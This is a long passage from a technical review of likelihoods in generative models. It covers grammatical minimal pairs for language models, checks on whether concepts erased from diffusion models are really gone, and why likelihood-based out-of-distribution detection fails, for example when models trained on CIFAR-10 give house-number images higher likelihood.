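Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if the shared message largely determines both, and the correlation was generally weaker in pairs whose meanings differed more. The difference between the two log-probabilities also correlated with the difference in people's ratings of how acceptable the sentences sound. In English this second correlation was weaker when the meanings were less alike, but in Chinese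 similarity of meaning had no clear effect on it.

GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked the grammatical sentence in about 80% of the English pairs. When Hu and colleagues mixed all the sentences together, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time across five scoring methods, some of which correct for sentence length or word frequency.

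Critics such as Evelina Leivada take this overlap as evidence against the method, since people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. The theory predicts the overlap, because unpaired sentences have very different messages. But it also supports part of the criticism, because a sentence's probability depends on both grammar and plausibility. Even if a model has learned the grammar perfectly, that probability alone can't show whether the sentence is grammatical.

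### Measuring a probability or asking a question

Another approach is to ask a language model which sentence is better. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared this with measuring probabilities directly, using six models from a small Flan-T5 to GPT-3.5. For the direct method, they compared the probabilities of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For prompting, they either asked about one sentence at a time or showed both and asked for the number of the better one.

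On 735 pairs from BLiMP and a similar collection, SyntaxGym, the direct method was nearly always the most accurate. It had an unfair advantage over prompts that showed only one sentence, because it always compared two. Showing both sentences in the prompt improved the answers of every model that was better than chance, but the direct method generally remained more accurate. The same pattern mostly held in a test of meaning, with pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The less a task and its prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the more weakly the answers correlated with the direct probabilities.

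Asking a model which of two sentences is better tests more than whether it has learned the rule, because the model must also interpret "a better English sentence" and turn a comparison into an answer. Hu and Levy liken this to the linguistic distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). They conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule.

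Their models are old, and the prompts contained no worked examples. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and found that asking a model and comparing its probabilities both gave high accuracy. The two methods may still measure different things. If a model's answers came from its own probabilities, the answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict a nearly identical model's. Song found no evidence that they do.

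*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion depends on failing to find an effect. It adds that, if the conclusion is right, a model may judge grammar from something like factual knowledge, such as knowing a bread recipe, and that this knowledge could be just as important as the knowledge behind the probabilities. But only the direct method is relevant to what the likelihoods have captured. That method also requires access that is often unavailable for closed models. OpenAI removed most of this access from one GPT-3.5 model two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted.

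### Competing wordings

Comparing probabilities directly can also mislead when the two inputs are answers to a question. The experimenter usually wants to know which idea the model favors, but the model splits the probability of each idea among its possible wordings. Suppose a model gives "computer" a probability of 0.2, "PC" 0.15, "desktop" 0.1 and "telephone" 0.3. The three wordings of the right answer total 0.45, but a test that compares only "computer" with "telephone" counts the model as wrong.

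Holtzman and colleagues called this problem surface form competition in 2021. One remedy is to divide each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, which reduces the advantage of wordings that are common everywhere. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) instead uses consistent formatting and careful prompts to limit the problem. Grammatical pairs are less affected because the two sentences share nearly all their words.

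### Is an erased concept really gone?

Developers sometimes edit an image generator to stop it producing a particular concept, such as nudity or the style of Van Gogh. They usually check the edit by prompting for the concept and looking at the output. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that a concept's absence from the output doesn't show that it is gone from the model. Likelihoods could provide a better test, because a model that has lost the concept should assign low likelihood to pictures of it.

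Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tried a version of this on nine erasure methods and six concepts. They took a picture of the erased concept and ran the edited model backwards to find starting noise from which it would regenerate the picture. Then they calculated how probable that noise was under the standard Gaussian from which the model normally draws it. They did the same for ordinary photographs and compared the two sets:

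$$\text{relative distance} = \frac{\text{distance of the erased concept's noise from typical noise}}{\text{distance of the ordinary photographs' noise from typical noise}}$$

Each distance compares two distributions of log-likelihoods. A value near 1 means that the edited model treats the erased concept like anything else, and a large value means successful erasure. In an illustration of successful erasure, the value is 43. The highest value for any real method was 2.49, for parachutes, and many values were close to those of the unedited model. The regenerated pictures were also close to the originals.

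This is good evidence that the edited models can still produce the pictures, but weaker evidence that they retain the concept. Running a diffusion model backwards works on many images, including some it would never normally generate. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a photograph of a church into small patches and shuffled them, and a model edited to remove churches could still roughly reproduce the result. However, the likelihoods differed between the intact and shuffled images. The noise this recovers has 16,384 values, so a typical draw has a negative log-likelihood of about 23,250 nats, with a standard deviation of about 90. The value was 23,050 for the intact church and 23,890 for the shuffled one, which is about seven standard deviations above typical.

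The score is also the likelihood of the noise, not of the picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues leave out the change in volume along the path from picture to noise, which the picture's likelihood would include. Two pictures can therefore map to equally likely noise and still have very different likelihoods.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that make a concept less likely from methods that only steer the model away from it when a prompt mentions it. The evidence comes from generated images. After an edit called UCE, a classifier found the erased object in 4.4% of images made from ordinary prompts. When Lu and colleagues searched for an artificial word to bring the object back, the figure rose to 71.2%. With gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, it stayed at 0.6%. But gradient ascent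 also damaged other concepts, which the classifier recognized in 52.2% of images, compared with 75.0% after UCE.

A likelihood test could separate the two cases more directly. It would compare the denoising error on photographs of churches before and after the edit, both with the caption "a church" and with no caption. If only the error with the caption rises, the edit has broken the link between the word and the image. If both errors rise, and the error on similar buildings doesn't, the model has become worse at modeling churches themselves.

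### Telling a rule from a surface cue

A pair is stronger evidence of a rule when the surface cues favour the wrong answer. Hu and Levy use "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is", so a higher probability for "are" is hard to explain without some sensitivity to the real subject, "keys". The right answer after "The keys" alone would be much weaker evidence, since "keys are" is a common sequence of words.

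Researchers can also cross two pairs so that a cue helps in one and hurts in the other. If $\ell(\text{is} \mid \text{key})$ is the log-probability of "is" after "The key", the combined score is

$$\left[\ell(\text{is} \mid \text{key}) - \ell(\text{are} \mid \text{key})\right] + \left[\ell(\text{are} \mid \text{keys}) - \ell(\text{is} \mid \text{keys})\right]$$

A general tendency to favour "is" raises the first bracket and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels. The remainder measures the model's sensitivity to whether the noun and verb agree. That sensitivity could still come from memorized phrases, so the same contrast should also hold with unusual words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) provides sentences for this test by filling BLiMP-style templates with words of controlled frequency.

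The same control would help with the cloth videos. One pair could show a flag in a steady wind, with the flag waving throughout in the possible video and suddenly freezing in the impossible one. A second pair could show a flag in still air that either keeps hanging or, impossibly, starts to wave. A model that assigns higher likelihood to videos with less motion would get the first pair wrong and the second right, while a model that has learned how wind moves cloth should get both right. Wan2.1's low error on pendulums is also hard to interpret without such a control, because a surface difference can raise the likelihood of the valid video as easily as that of the impossible one.

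## Do generative models give unfamiliar inputs low likelihood?

A single input, unlike a matched pair, has no second input to compare it with, so the only way to judge whether it is unfamiliar is to compare its marginal likelihood $p(x)$ with a threshold. The idea of using this comparison to catch unreliable predictions goes back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994). Companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a network would stay reliable in routine use, and inputs unlike the training data were an important source of error. Bishop's example was a network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines.

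The proposed rule is to fit a density model to the training inputs and refuse to predict whenever $p(x)$ is too low. Low density should mean that the training set had few examples nearby, so the network had little chance to learn the right answer there. A panel at a 2017 workshop on Bayesian inference was still suggesting this rule. By then generative models fitted images far better than any model available in 1994, so the rule should have worked better too.

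### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, whose tiny photographs show animals and vehicles, and scored images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They trained another on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and scored the handwritten digits of MNIST. These are the averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more probable:

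| Training set | Its own training images | Its own test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Both models give the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than even the images they were trained on. For CIFAR-10, the average gap between the house numbers and the test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits for a whole image. By this average, a house number has about $10^{994}$ times the density of a CIFAR-10 test image. The histograms show the whole SVHN set shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images can't be responsible for the gap. A threshold low enough to accept nearly all of CIFAR-10 would also accept the house numbers.

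Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. Glow also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than its training data after learning from CelebA's celebrity faces. After training on ImageNet, it favoured SVHN by a wide margin and the two CIFAR sets by a modest one. (Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang reported the CIFAR-10 result for Glow independently in the same year.)

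Stopping training early can't fix the problem, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained copies of Glow changed almost nothing. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

The failure disappears when the two datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, as Bishop's rule predicts. The result also depends on which unfamiliar dataset is tested. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and measured 2.13 bits per dimension on SVHN, 3.12 on CIFAR-10 itself and 3.33 on shrunken CelebA faces. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the rule failed for SVHN but held for the faces.

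The model trained on CIFAR-10 fits house numbers worse than a model trained on them. A Glow trained on SVHN scores 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN's test images, against 2.389 for the CIFAR-10 model, a difference of about 1,000 bits per image. This gap can't be seen from $p(x)$ alone, because house numbers are much easier to predict than CIFAR-10 images.

### Images that the models never generate

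A model doesn't typically generate the images to which it gives the highest density. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 produces pictures that resemble CIFAR-10, even though it gives higher density to house numbers and flat grey squares.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, went looking for the most probable images of several diffusion models. A diffusion model usually generates an image by removing noise in small steps and adding a little fresh noise at each one. Their sampler starts from pure noise and proceeds normally down to a chosen noise level. From there it follows the same denoising direction but adds no fresh noise, which steers it towards the most probable image that could lie behind the noisy one. (It would find that image exactly if the data were Gaussian. For photographs it is an approximation.)

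The results depend on when the sampler switches. Switching under heavy noise gives blank images, under moderate noise cartoon-like images with flat colours and clean outlines, and under light noise blurry photographs. The training data contained photographs of faces, churches and everyday objects, but no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues drew 512 ordinary samples at various noise levels, and none was as probable, given the noisy image, as the one their method found. They conclude that ordinary sampling never returns such images in practice.

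They also blurred real photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the compressed file was. That figure probably overstates the relationship among ordinary photographs, since six in seven of the images were blurred, some so heavily that little of the face remained. The blurring test doesn't have this weakness, because it compares each photograph with a copy that contains less detail.

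### How much do the likelihoods of real images vary?

A diffusion model's likelihood is usually a bound or the result of a long calculation, so errors in it might explain some of these oddities. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network that outputs an image's log-density directly, in a single run.

Let $y$ be an image $x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $t$, and let the energy be $U(y,t) = -\log p(y \mid t)$. Ordinary diffusion training teaches a network the slope of $U$ with respect to the image. Slopes alone leave the heights uncertain. If two kinds of image form separate hills with no data between them, measuring the slopes on each hill can't show which is higher. Under enough noise, however, the hills merge. Guth and colleagues therefore also teach the network how the energy changes with the noise level,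 using the identity

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{2t} - \frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2t^2} \;\middle|\; y\right]$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image. The training program added the noise itself, so it knows $y - x$ and can compute the bracket for every example. The network learns to match the average of these values.

Once both slopes are right, the energy is correct except for a single constant, the same for every image and noise level. The highest noise level fixes that constant, because there the noisy images follow almost exactly a Gaussian whose entropy is known:

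$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(y, t_{\max})\right] = \frac{d}{2}\log\left(2\pi e\, t_{\max}\right)$$

In a synthetic problem with 1,000 dimensions and a known density, this method recovered the true energy, while learning only the slopes on clean data did not. For real images, its values are not guaranteed to be exact. It scores 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while the standard calculation with an ordinary diffusion network takes over three hours.

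To test how much the densities depend on the particular training images, Guth and colleagues split ImageNet in two, shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, and trained one network on each half. With few training images, the two networks gave the same picture very different densities. With 100,000 images each, they agreed closely on every picture, so chance differences between training sets hardly matter at that size. The networks have the same architecture and objective, so they could still share an error, which Guth and colleagues say agreement can't rule out.

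The densities of real photographs vary enormously. Among the 50,000 test images, in greyscale, the most probable has about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the density of the least probable. This range is about 11 bits per dimension, roughly ten times the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow, although the models and image sizes differ, so the comparison is only approximate. The most probable photographs show a small object on a blank, often white background, and the least probable are densely textured. Changing a picture's brightness has little effect on its density, but raising the contrast makes it less probable.

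Textured photographs can still turn up despite their much lower density. The chance of drawing an image of a given density is that density multiplied by the volume of all such images, so textured images must occupy vastly more volume than plain ones. For the same reason, a model can give blank images a very high density and never generate one.

The spread is a problem for Bishop's rule even without any unfamiliar data. A density threshold applied to ImageNet would reject busy photographs and keep plain ones, although both come from the training distribution.

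### The same ranking from many networks

Lu, Hao and Chen argue in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) that the house numbers are only the most visible example of a general tendency for networks to give simpler data higher density. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several networks and found much the same order each time, with smooth images on plain backgrounds at the top and cluttered images with fine texture at the bottom.

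Some of these networks have no likelihood of their own. Lu, Hao and Chen therefore separate a trained network from the density estimate that someone builds out of it. An autoregressive model comes with its own estimate. For a network that only turns an image into a list of features, they borrow the formula of a normalizing flow. If $f(x)$ is the list of features and $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$ are the factors by which the network stretches small changes to the image in different directions (the non-zero singular values of its Jacobian), the estimate is

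$$\log \hat p(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \sum_{i=1}^{r} \log \sigma_i$$

where $p_0$ is a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. For a flow this is the exact likelihood. For other networks it is a score that needn't integrate to one, and its meaning depends on whether the features really follow $p_0$.

To measure simplicity, they used the size of each image as a JPEG file and the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A positive number below means that simpler images get higher density:

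| Network | What it learned to do | Correlation with small JPEG size | Correlation with small brightness differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Predict the next pixel | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | Remove noise | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | Predict the next pixel, with a transformer | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | Predict the features of hidden parts of an image | 0.58 | 0.59 |

I-JEPA is the most surprising entry because it was not trained to generate images or estimate their density. The diffusion model, released by Guth and colleagues, was trained on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10, but its ranking of the CIFAR-10 images still has a correlation of 0.89 with PixelCNN++'s.

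DINOv2 doesn't fit the pattern. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 was almost unrelated to those of PixelCNN++, iGPT and the diffusion model, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.02. Lu, Hao and Chen attribute this to enlarging the 32-pixel images to the much higher resolution that DINOv2 expects. On ImageNet photographs of eagles, which don't need enlarging, DINOv2 did rank simple images higher, and the three networks tested there had correlations with JPEG size between 0.51 and 0.66. That supports the explanation, but I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged CIFAR-10 images and still ranked simple ones higher, so something about DINOv2 must matter too.

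### Training on one complicated image

The preference might simply reflect the training data, if plain images are common there. To test this, Lu, Hao and Chen retrained three models on only the least probable tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, which contains the most complex images. Then they retrained them on the single least probable image, which happened to be the same one for all three models. The next table gives the correlation of each new ranking with the original. Where there are two numbers, they come from two points in training:

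| Model | Trained on the least probable tenth | Trained on one image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Glow | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.48 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.02 |

Before training, iGPT's ranking is unrelated to its final one, but training on a single cluttered picture produces nearly the whole order. Glow's single-image result is less striking because the untrained network already partly produces this order. PixelCNN++ loses the ranking when trained on one image and instead seems to give higher likelihood to pictures with similar colours and textures.

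The first two models therefore rank images by likelihood in nearly the same order whichever images they were trained on, so a high likelihood for a plain picture is not evidence that the model has learned that such pictures are common.

When Lu, Hao and Chen added faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN house numbers, Glow's likelihood for them fell below its likelihood for CIFAR-10, reversing the ranking of the two datasets. They give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. But the pixel variance they report for SVHN rose by only 0.00004, which implies that 0.0064 was the standard deviation, or less than two steps of brightness out of 255. A person would still see the same house numbers, so the drop in likelihood didn't come from a change in the subject of the pictures.

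Their claim about corrected scores is less well supported. Other researchers have tried to remove the preference for simple images by adjusting the likelihood for the size of the compressed file. Lu, Hao and Chen applied a JPEG correction of this kind to Glow and report that the new ranking still has a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. They conclude that such corrections leave the underlying order intact. They don't give the formula, but they call the score "Glow+JPEG complexity" and define JPEG complexity as the negative of the file size, so simpler images have larger values. If the name is literal, the score rewards simplicity twice, and we should expect a correlation near 1. A correction in the other direction might give a very different order.

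### A report of the opposite

One recent model seems to contradict all this. In *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026) learn an energy by classification. Their network receives a noisy image and a slightly altered copy, often at a different noise level, and learns to tell which is the original. The best possible classifier gives the difference in energy between the two. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, their model scored 2.94 bits per dimension, compared with 3.36 for the model of Guth and colleagues.

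Yu and colleagues write that their model gives sharper images high probability and blurrier ones low probability. If a better density model reverses the usual order, the preference for simpler images might be a flaw of weaker models. But Guth and colleagues warn that differences in how researchers prepare images and estimate likelihood can shift likelihood scores by half a bit or more, so the lower score of Yu and colleagues' model doesn't establish that it is better.

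The claim about sharpness also rests on looking at the most and least probable test images, without any measurement of sharpness or complexity. Yu and colleagues see sharp contours and shapes in the probable images and regular geometric patterns in the improbable ones, which they call consistent with Guth and colleagues. This description is compatible with the other findings, because a small object on a white background has a sharp outline but is still very simple, and a picture covered in a repeating pattern could easily count as dense texture.

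In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026) found the usual order. They used their model to score different ways of filling in a missing part of the same picture, and it generally gave the smoother versions higher probability than the more detailed ones. This comparison is better controlled than one between unrelated photographs, because the visible part of the picture stays the same. The result isn't fully independent of Guth and colleagues' evidence, though, because the model extends their method and the two papers share two authors. The blurring test that Karczewski and colleagues ran on faces would show whether sharpness itself raises the likelihood in Yu and colleagues' model. If it does, blurring a photograph should lower its likelihood.

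## Why can unfamiliar inputs get high likelihood?

The average log-likelihood of a set of unfamiliar inputs has two parts, and only one of them depends on how well the model fits those inputs. If $q$ is their distribution and $p$ is the model's density, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log p(x)\right] = -H(q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q \,\|\, p\right)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how spread out the inputs are, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the model fits them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) argue in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that entropy explains the failure on house numbers. (OOD means out-of-distribution, the usual term for unfamiliar inputs.) Simple images have low entropy, so the model can fit them badly and still give them a higher likelihood than the training data.

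### A perfect model that fails

Unfamiliar inputs can get high likelihood even when the model isn't a neural network. Suppose the familiar data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the model is exactly that Gaussian. The log-density of a point is then a constant minus half its squared distance from the centre. For familiar data the squared distance averages 3,072, so the log-density averages 1,536 nats below its value at the centre.

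Unfamiliar data from a Gaussian with the same centre and a quarter of the variance have an average squared distance of 768 from that centre, which lowers their log-likelihood by only 384 nats. Their log-likelihood is therefore 1,152 nats higher on average than that of the familiar data, even though the model of the familiar data is perfect. In terms of the identity, their lower entropy raises the average by 2,129 nats and their misfit lowers it by 977.

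Unfamiliar inputs could have a higher average even if many of them were exceptions, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound from Chebyshev's inequality. When one input of each kind is drawn at random, the unfamiliar one has the higher likelihood with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is its average lead over the familiar one and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that lead. In the Gaussian example, this bound is more than 99.8%.

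The Glow results allow a rough version of the same sum for house numbers. In bits per dimension, they scored 2.057 under the Glow trained on them and 2.389 under the one trained on CIFAR-10, which scored 3.464 on its own test images. If each model's score on its own kind of data is close to the entropy of that data, the house numbers gain 1.407 bits per dimension from low entropy and lose only 0.332 to misfit. (Both scores are upper limits on the entropies, so the split is approximate.)

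Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and they accept that Glow's poor fit to CIFAR-10 may be part of the problem. If a perfect model of CIFAR-10 gave house numbers no density, the misfit would be infinite and low entropy couldn't make up for it, but Glow's misfit is finite.

### Typical sets

The Gaussian's density is highest at its centre, where the log-density is 1,536 nats above that of an average sample, yet samples almost never come near it. Nearly all of them lie in a shell between 53 and 58 units from the centre, close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, because there is so much more volume at that distance. Fewer than one sample in $10^{424}$ falls within half that distance of the centre. The shell is the Gaussian's typical set. A distribution's typical set consists of the points whose log-density is close to the average.

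Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers are like points near the centre, too dense to be typical. A detector should therefore reject likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Their test works on a batch of $M$ images:

1. Average $-\log p(x)$ over the training images.
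2. Do the same for the batch and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. Compute this difference for many batches of held-out familiar images, and set the threshold so that 99% of them pass.

These are some of the percentages of unfamiliar batches that the test caught. It also rejected up to 5% of familiar batches:

| Model | Unfamiliar images | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
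| Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow trained on FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The test does well on house numbers and digits when given ten images from the same source at once, but a system that receives one image at a time usually can't rely on having such a batch. The letters in the last row are harder to detect, because their likelihoods under PixelCNN are almost exactly the same as those of the clothes. The same problem occurs with CIFAR images when Glow is trained on celebrity faces. The average likelihood of the CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of held-out faces, so no threshold on distance from the training average could reject the CIFAR images and keep the faces.

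In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) tested single images. Their two-sided test measures how far an image's likelihood is from the median for familiar images. They also designed a white-noise test, which uses the model to predict each pixel value from the earlier ones and checks whether the errors are correlated. For familiar images the errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise. For unfamiliar images the model's predictions miss some of the structure, so neighbouring errors tend to be correlated.

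They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector finds a random unfamiliar image more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are results for models of CIFAR-10:

| Model and test | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, low likelihood | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| PixelCNN++, two-sided | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| PixelCNN++, white noise | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Plain Gaussian, low likelihood | 0.02 | 0.77 |
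| Plain Gaussian, two-sided | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Plain Gaussian, white noise | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The two-sided test improves detection of house numbers but worsens detection of faces, whose likelihoods were already low enough for the ordinary rule to catch. The Gaussian rows show that the failure isn't limited to deep networks. A Gaussian captures only the average image and how pairs of pixel values vary together, yet it does even worse than PixelCNN++ on house numbers.

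The Gaussian's success with the white-noise test also shows that these benchmarks are easy. When Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, none of the three tests scored above 0.58 with PixelCNN++. Both sets come from the same larger collection, so their images have similar textures and differ mainly in the objects they show.

A flow maps each image to a point in a Gaussian, so one can also test typicality by checking whether that point lies on a shell about 55.4 from the centre. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) found that flows trained on CIFAR-10 map images of house numbers to almost exactly that distance, so the test does not flag them as unfamiliar. Smoothing an image moved its point towards the centre, and adding noise moved it away. Osada and colleagues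 suspect that house numbers would otherwise lie far outside the shell, and that their simplicity happens to move them back onto it.

If so, the Gaussian term in the flow's likelihood is about the same for both kinds of image. The house numbers' higher likelihood must then come from the other term, which measures how the map changes volume. These images can therefore have an atypical total likelihood even though their position in the Gaussian is typical.

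Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, question whether the typical set should be used this way. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads. A run of 100 heads isn't typical, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75. If we replace one of those sequences in the typical set with the run of 100 heads, the new set is the same size and slightly more probable. A test based on the new set would accept 100 heads and reject an ordinary-looking sequence.

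A test can sensibly count heads and ignore which sequence came up, but then somebody has to choose what to count. Zhang and colleagues prove that, whatever the choice, the test will miss some kinds of unfamiliar data. For example, suppose each sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian is moved around the centre, at a constant distance, until it reaches a diagonal line. The samples now lie along a line instead of forming a cloud, but their densities are the same as before, so neither a low-likelihood test nor a typicality test can detect the change.

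### Features that most images share

None of this explains why house numbers, which the model never saw in training, should lie in a dense region at all. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the reason inside the flows. A flow such as Glow consists of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, $a$, unchanged and uses it to transform the other part, $b$:

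$$b \;\leftarrow\; \left(b + t(a)\right) \odot e^{s(a)}$$

A network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from $a$, and $\odot$ means that each value has its own scale. The layer adds the sum of the entries of $s$ to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies whatever remains of $b$ after the shift, which moves the result away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the likelihood. The remainder is small only if $-t(a)$ predicts $b$ accurately, so the likelihood is high when the network can predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones.

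In the usual design, $a$ and $b$ alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours of similar colour. Kirichenko and colleagues show that a flow trained on images of clothes also predicts the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well.

Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the whole top or bottom half of the image in each layer. The flow trained on clothes still reconstructed the hidden half of a digit from the visible half, although it couldn't have learned from clothes how to guess it. They conclude that an earlier layer had encoded information about the hidden half in the visible one, a method that also works on any image. Flows did learn to tell datasets apart when the researchers explicitly trained them to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one, but ordinary training doesn't lead them to do this.

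Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, measured how much of the likelihood comes from such local detail. They compared each pixel with the average of its three-by-three neighbourhood and scored each image by how common its differences were. This crude score correlated at more than 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods. For small versions of Glow that saw only 8-by-8-pixel patches, the correlation was more than 0.95.

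They also made hybrids of two images, taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one and the positions of the waves from the other. To a person, a hybrid looks like the image that supplied the positions. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with that of the other. So Glow's likelihood depends mostly on the general texture and hardly at all on what the picture shows.

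A model's architecture also affects which inputs get high likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with layers that connect all the pixels. When trained on images of clothes, the modified model detected digits with an AUROC of 0.81, up from 0.15, but it fit the clothes much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.

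Coupling layers can't be the whole cause, because PixelCNN and the plain Gaussian don't have them and still give unfamiliar inputs high likelihood. Both models can exploit correlations between nearby pixels, so the broader explanation based on those correlations covers them too.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point to another design choice. Glow maps its data to a single cloud, even when the data form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. Stretching one cloud over two clusters can leave areas of high density between them. When they gave Glow one cloud for trousers and another for sneakers, the average log-likelihood of handwritten digits fell by about 1,300 nats. Yet models with a single cloud still gave unfamiliar inputs high likelihood after training on trousers alone or sneakers alone, which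 a single cloud presumably fits much better.

### Thin regions

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a region can have high probability density and yet almost never produce a sample. For example, a model in three dimensions might put all but a millionth of its probability on a sheet one unit long, one unit wide and a billionth of a unit thick. The remaining millionth is on a distant thread, one unit long and a billionth of a unit thick in both other directions. The thread is about 1,000 times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

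The thread is denser because it has one dimension fewer. Each further dimension a region loses concentrates the same amount of probability in far less volume, raising the density by another huge factor. This also explains why the failure goes only one way. If the unfamiliar images filled more dimensions than the familiar ones, a high density there would add up to a large share of the probability, and the model would generate such images.

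Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate each image's local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which one can move from it without leaving the region where the model concentrates its probability. For a flow, they count the directions that the map from the Gaussian to the image stretches by more than a set amount, which they calibrate on the training data. An image passes as familiar only if both its likelihood and its dimension are high enough. These are some of the AUROCs:

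| Training set and unfamiliar set | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

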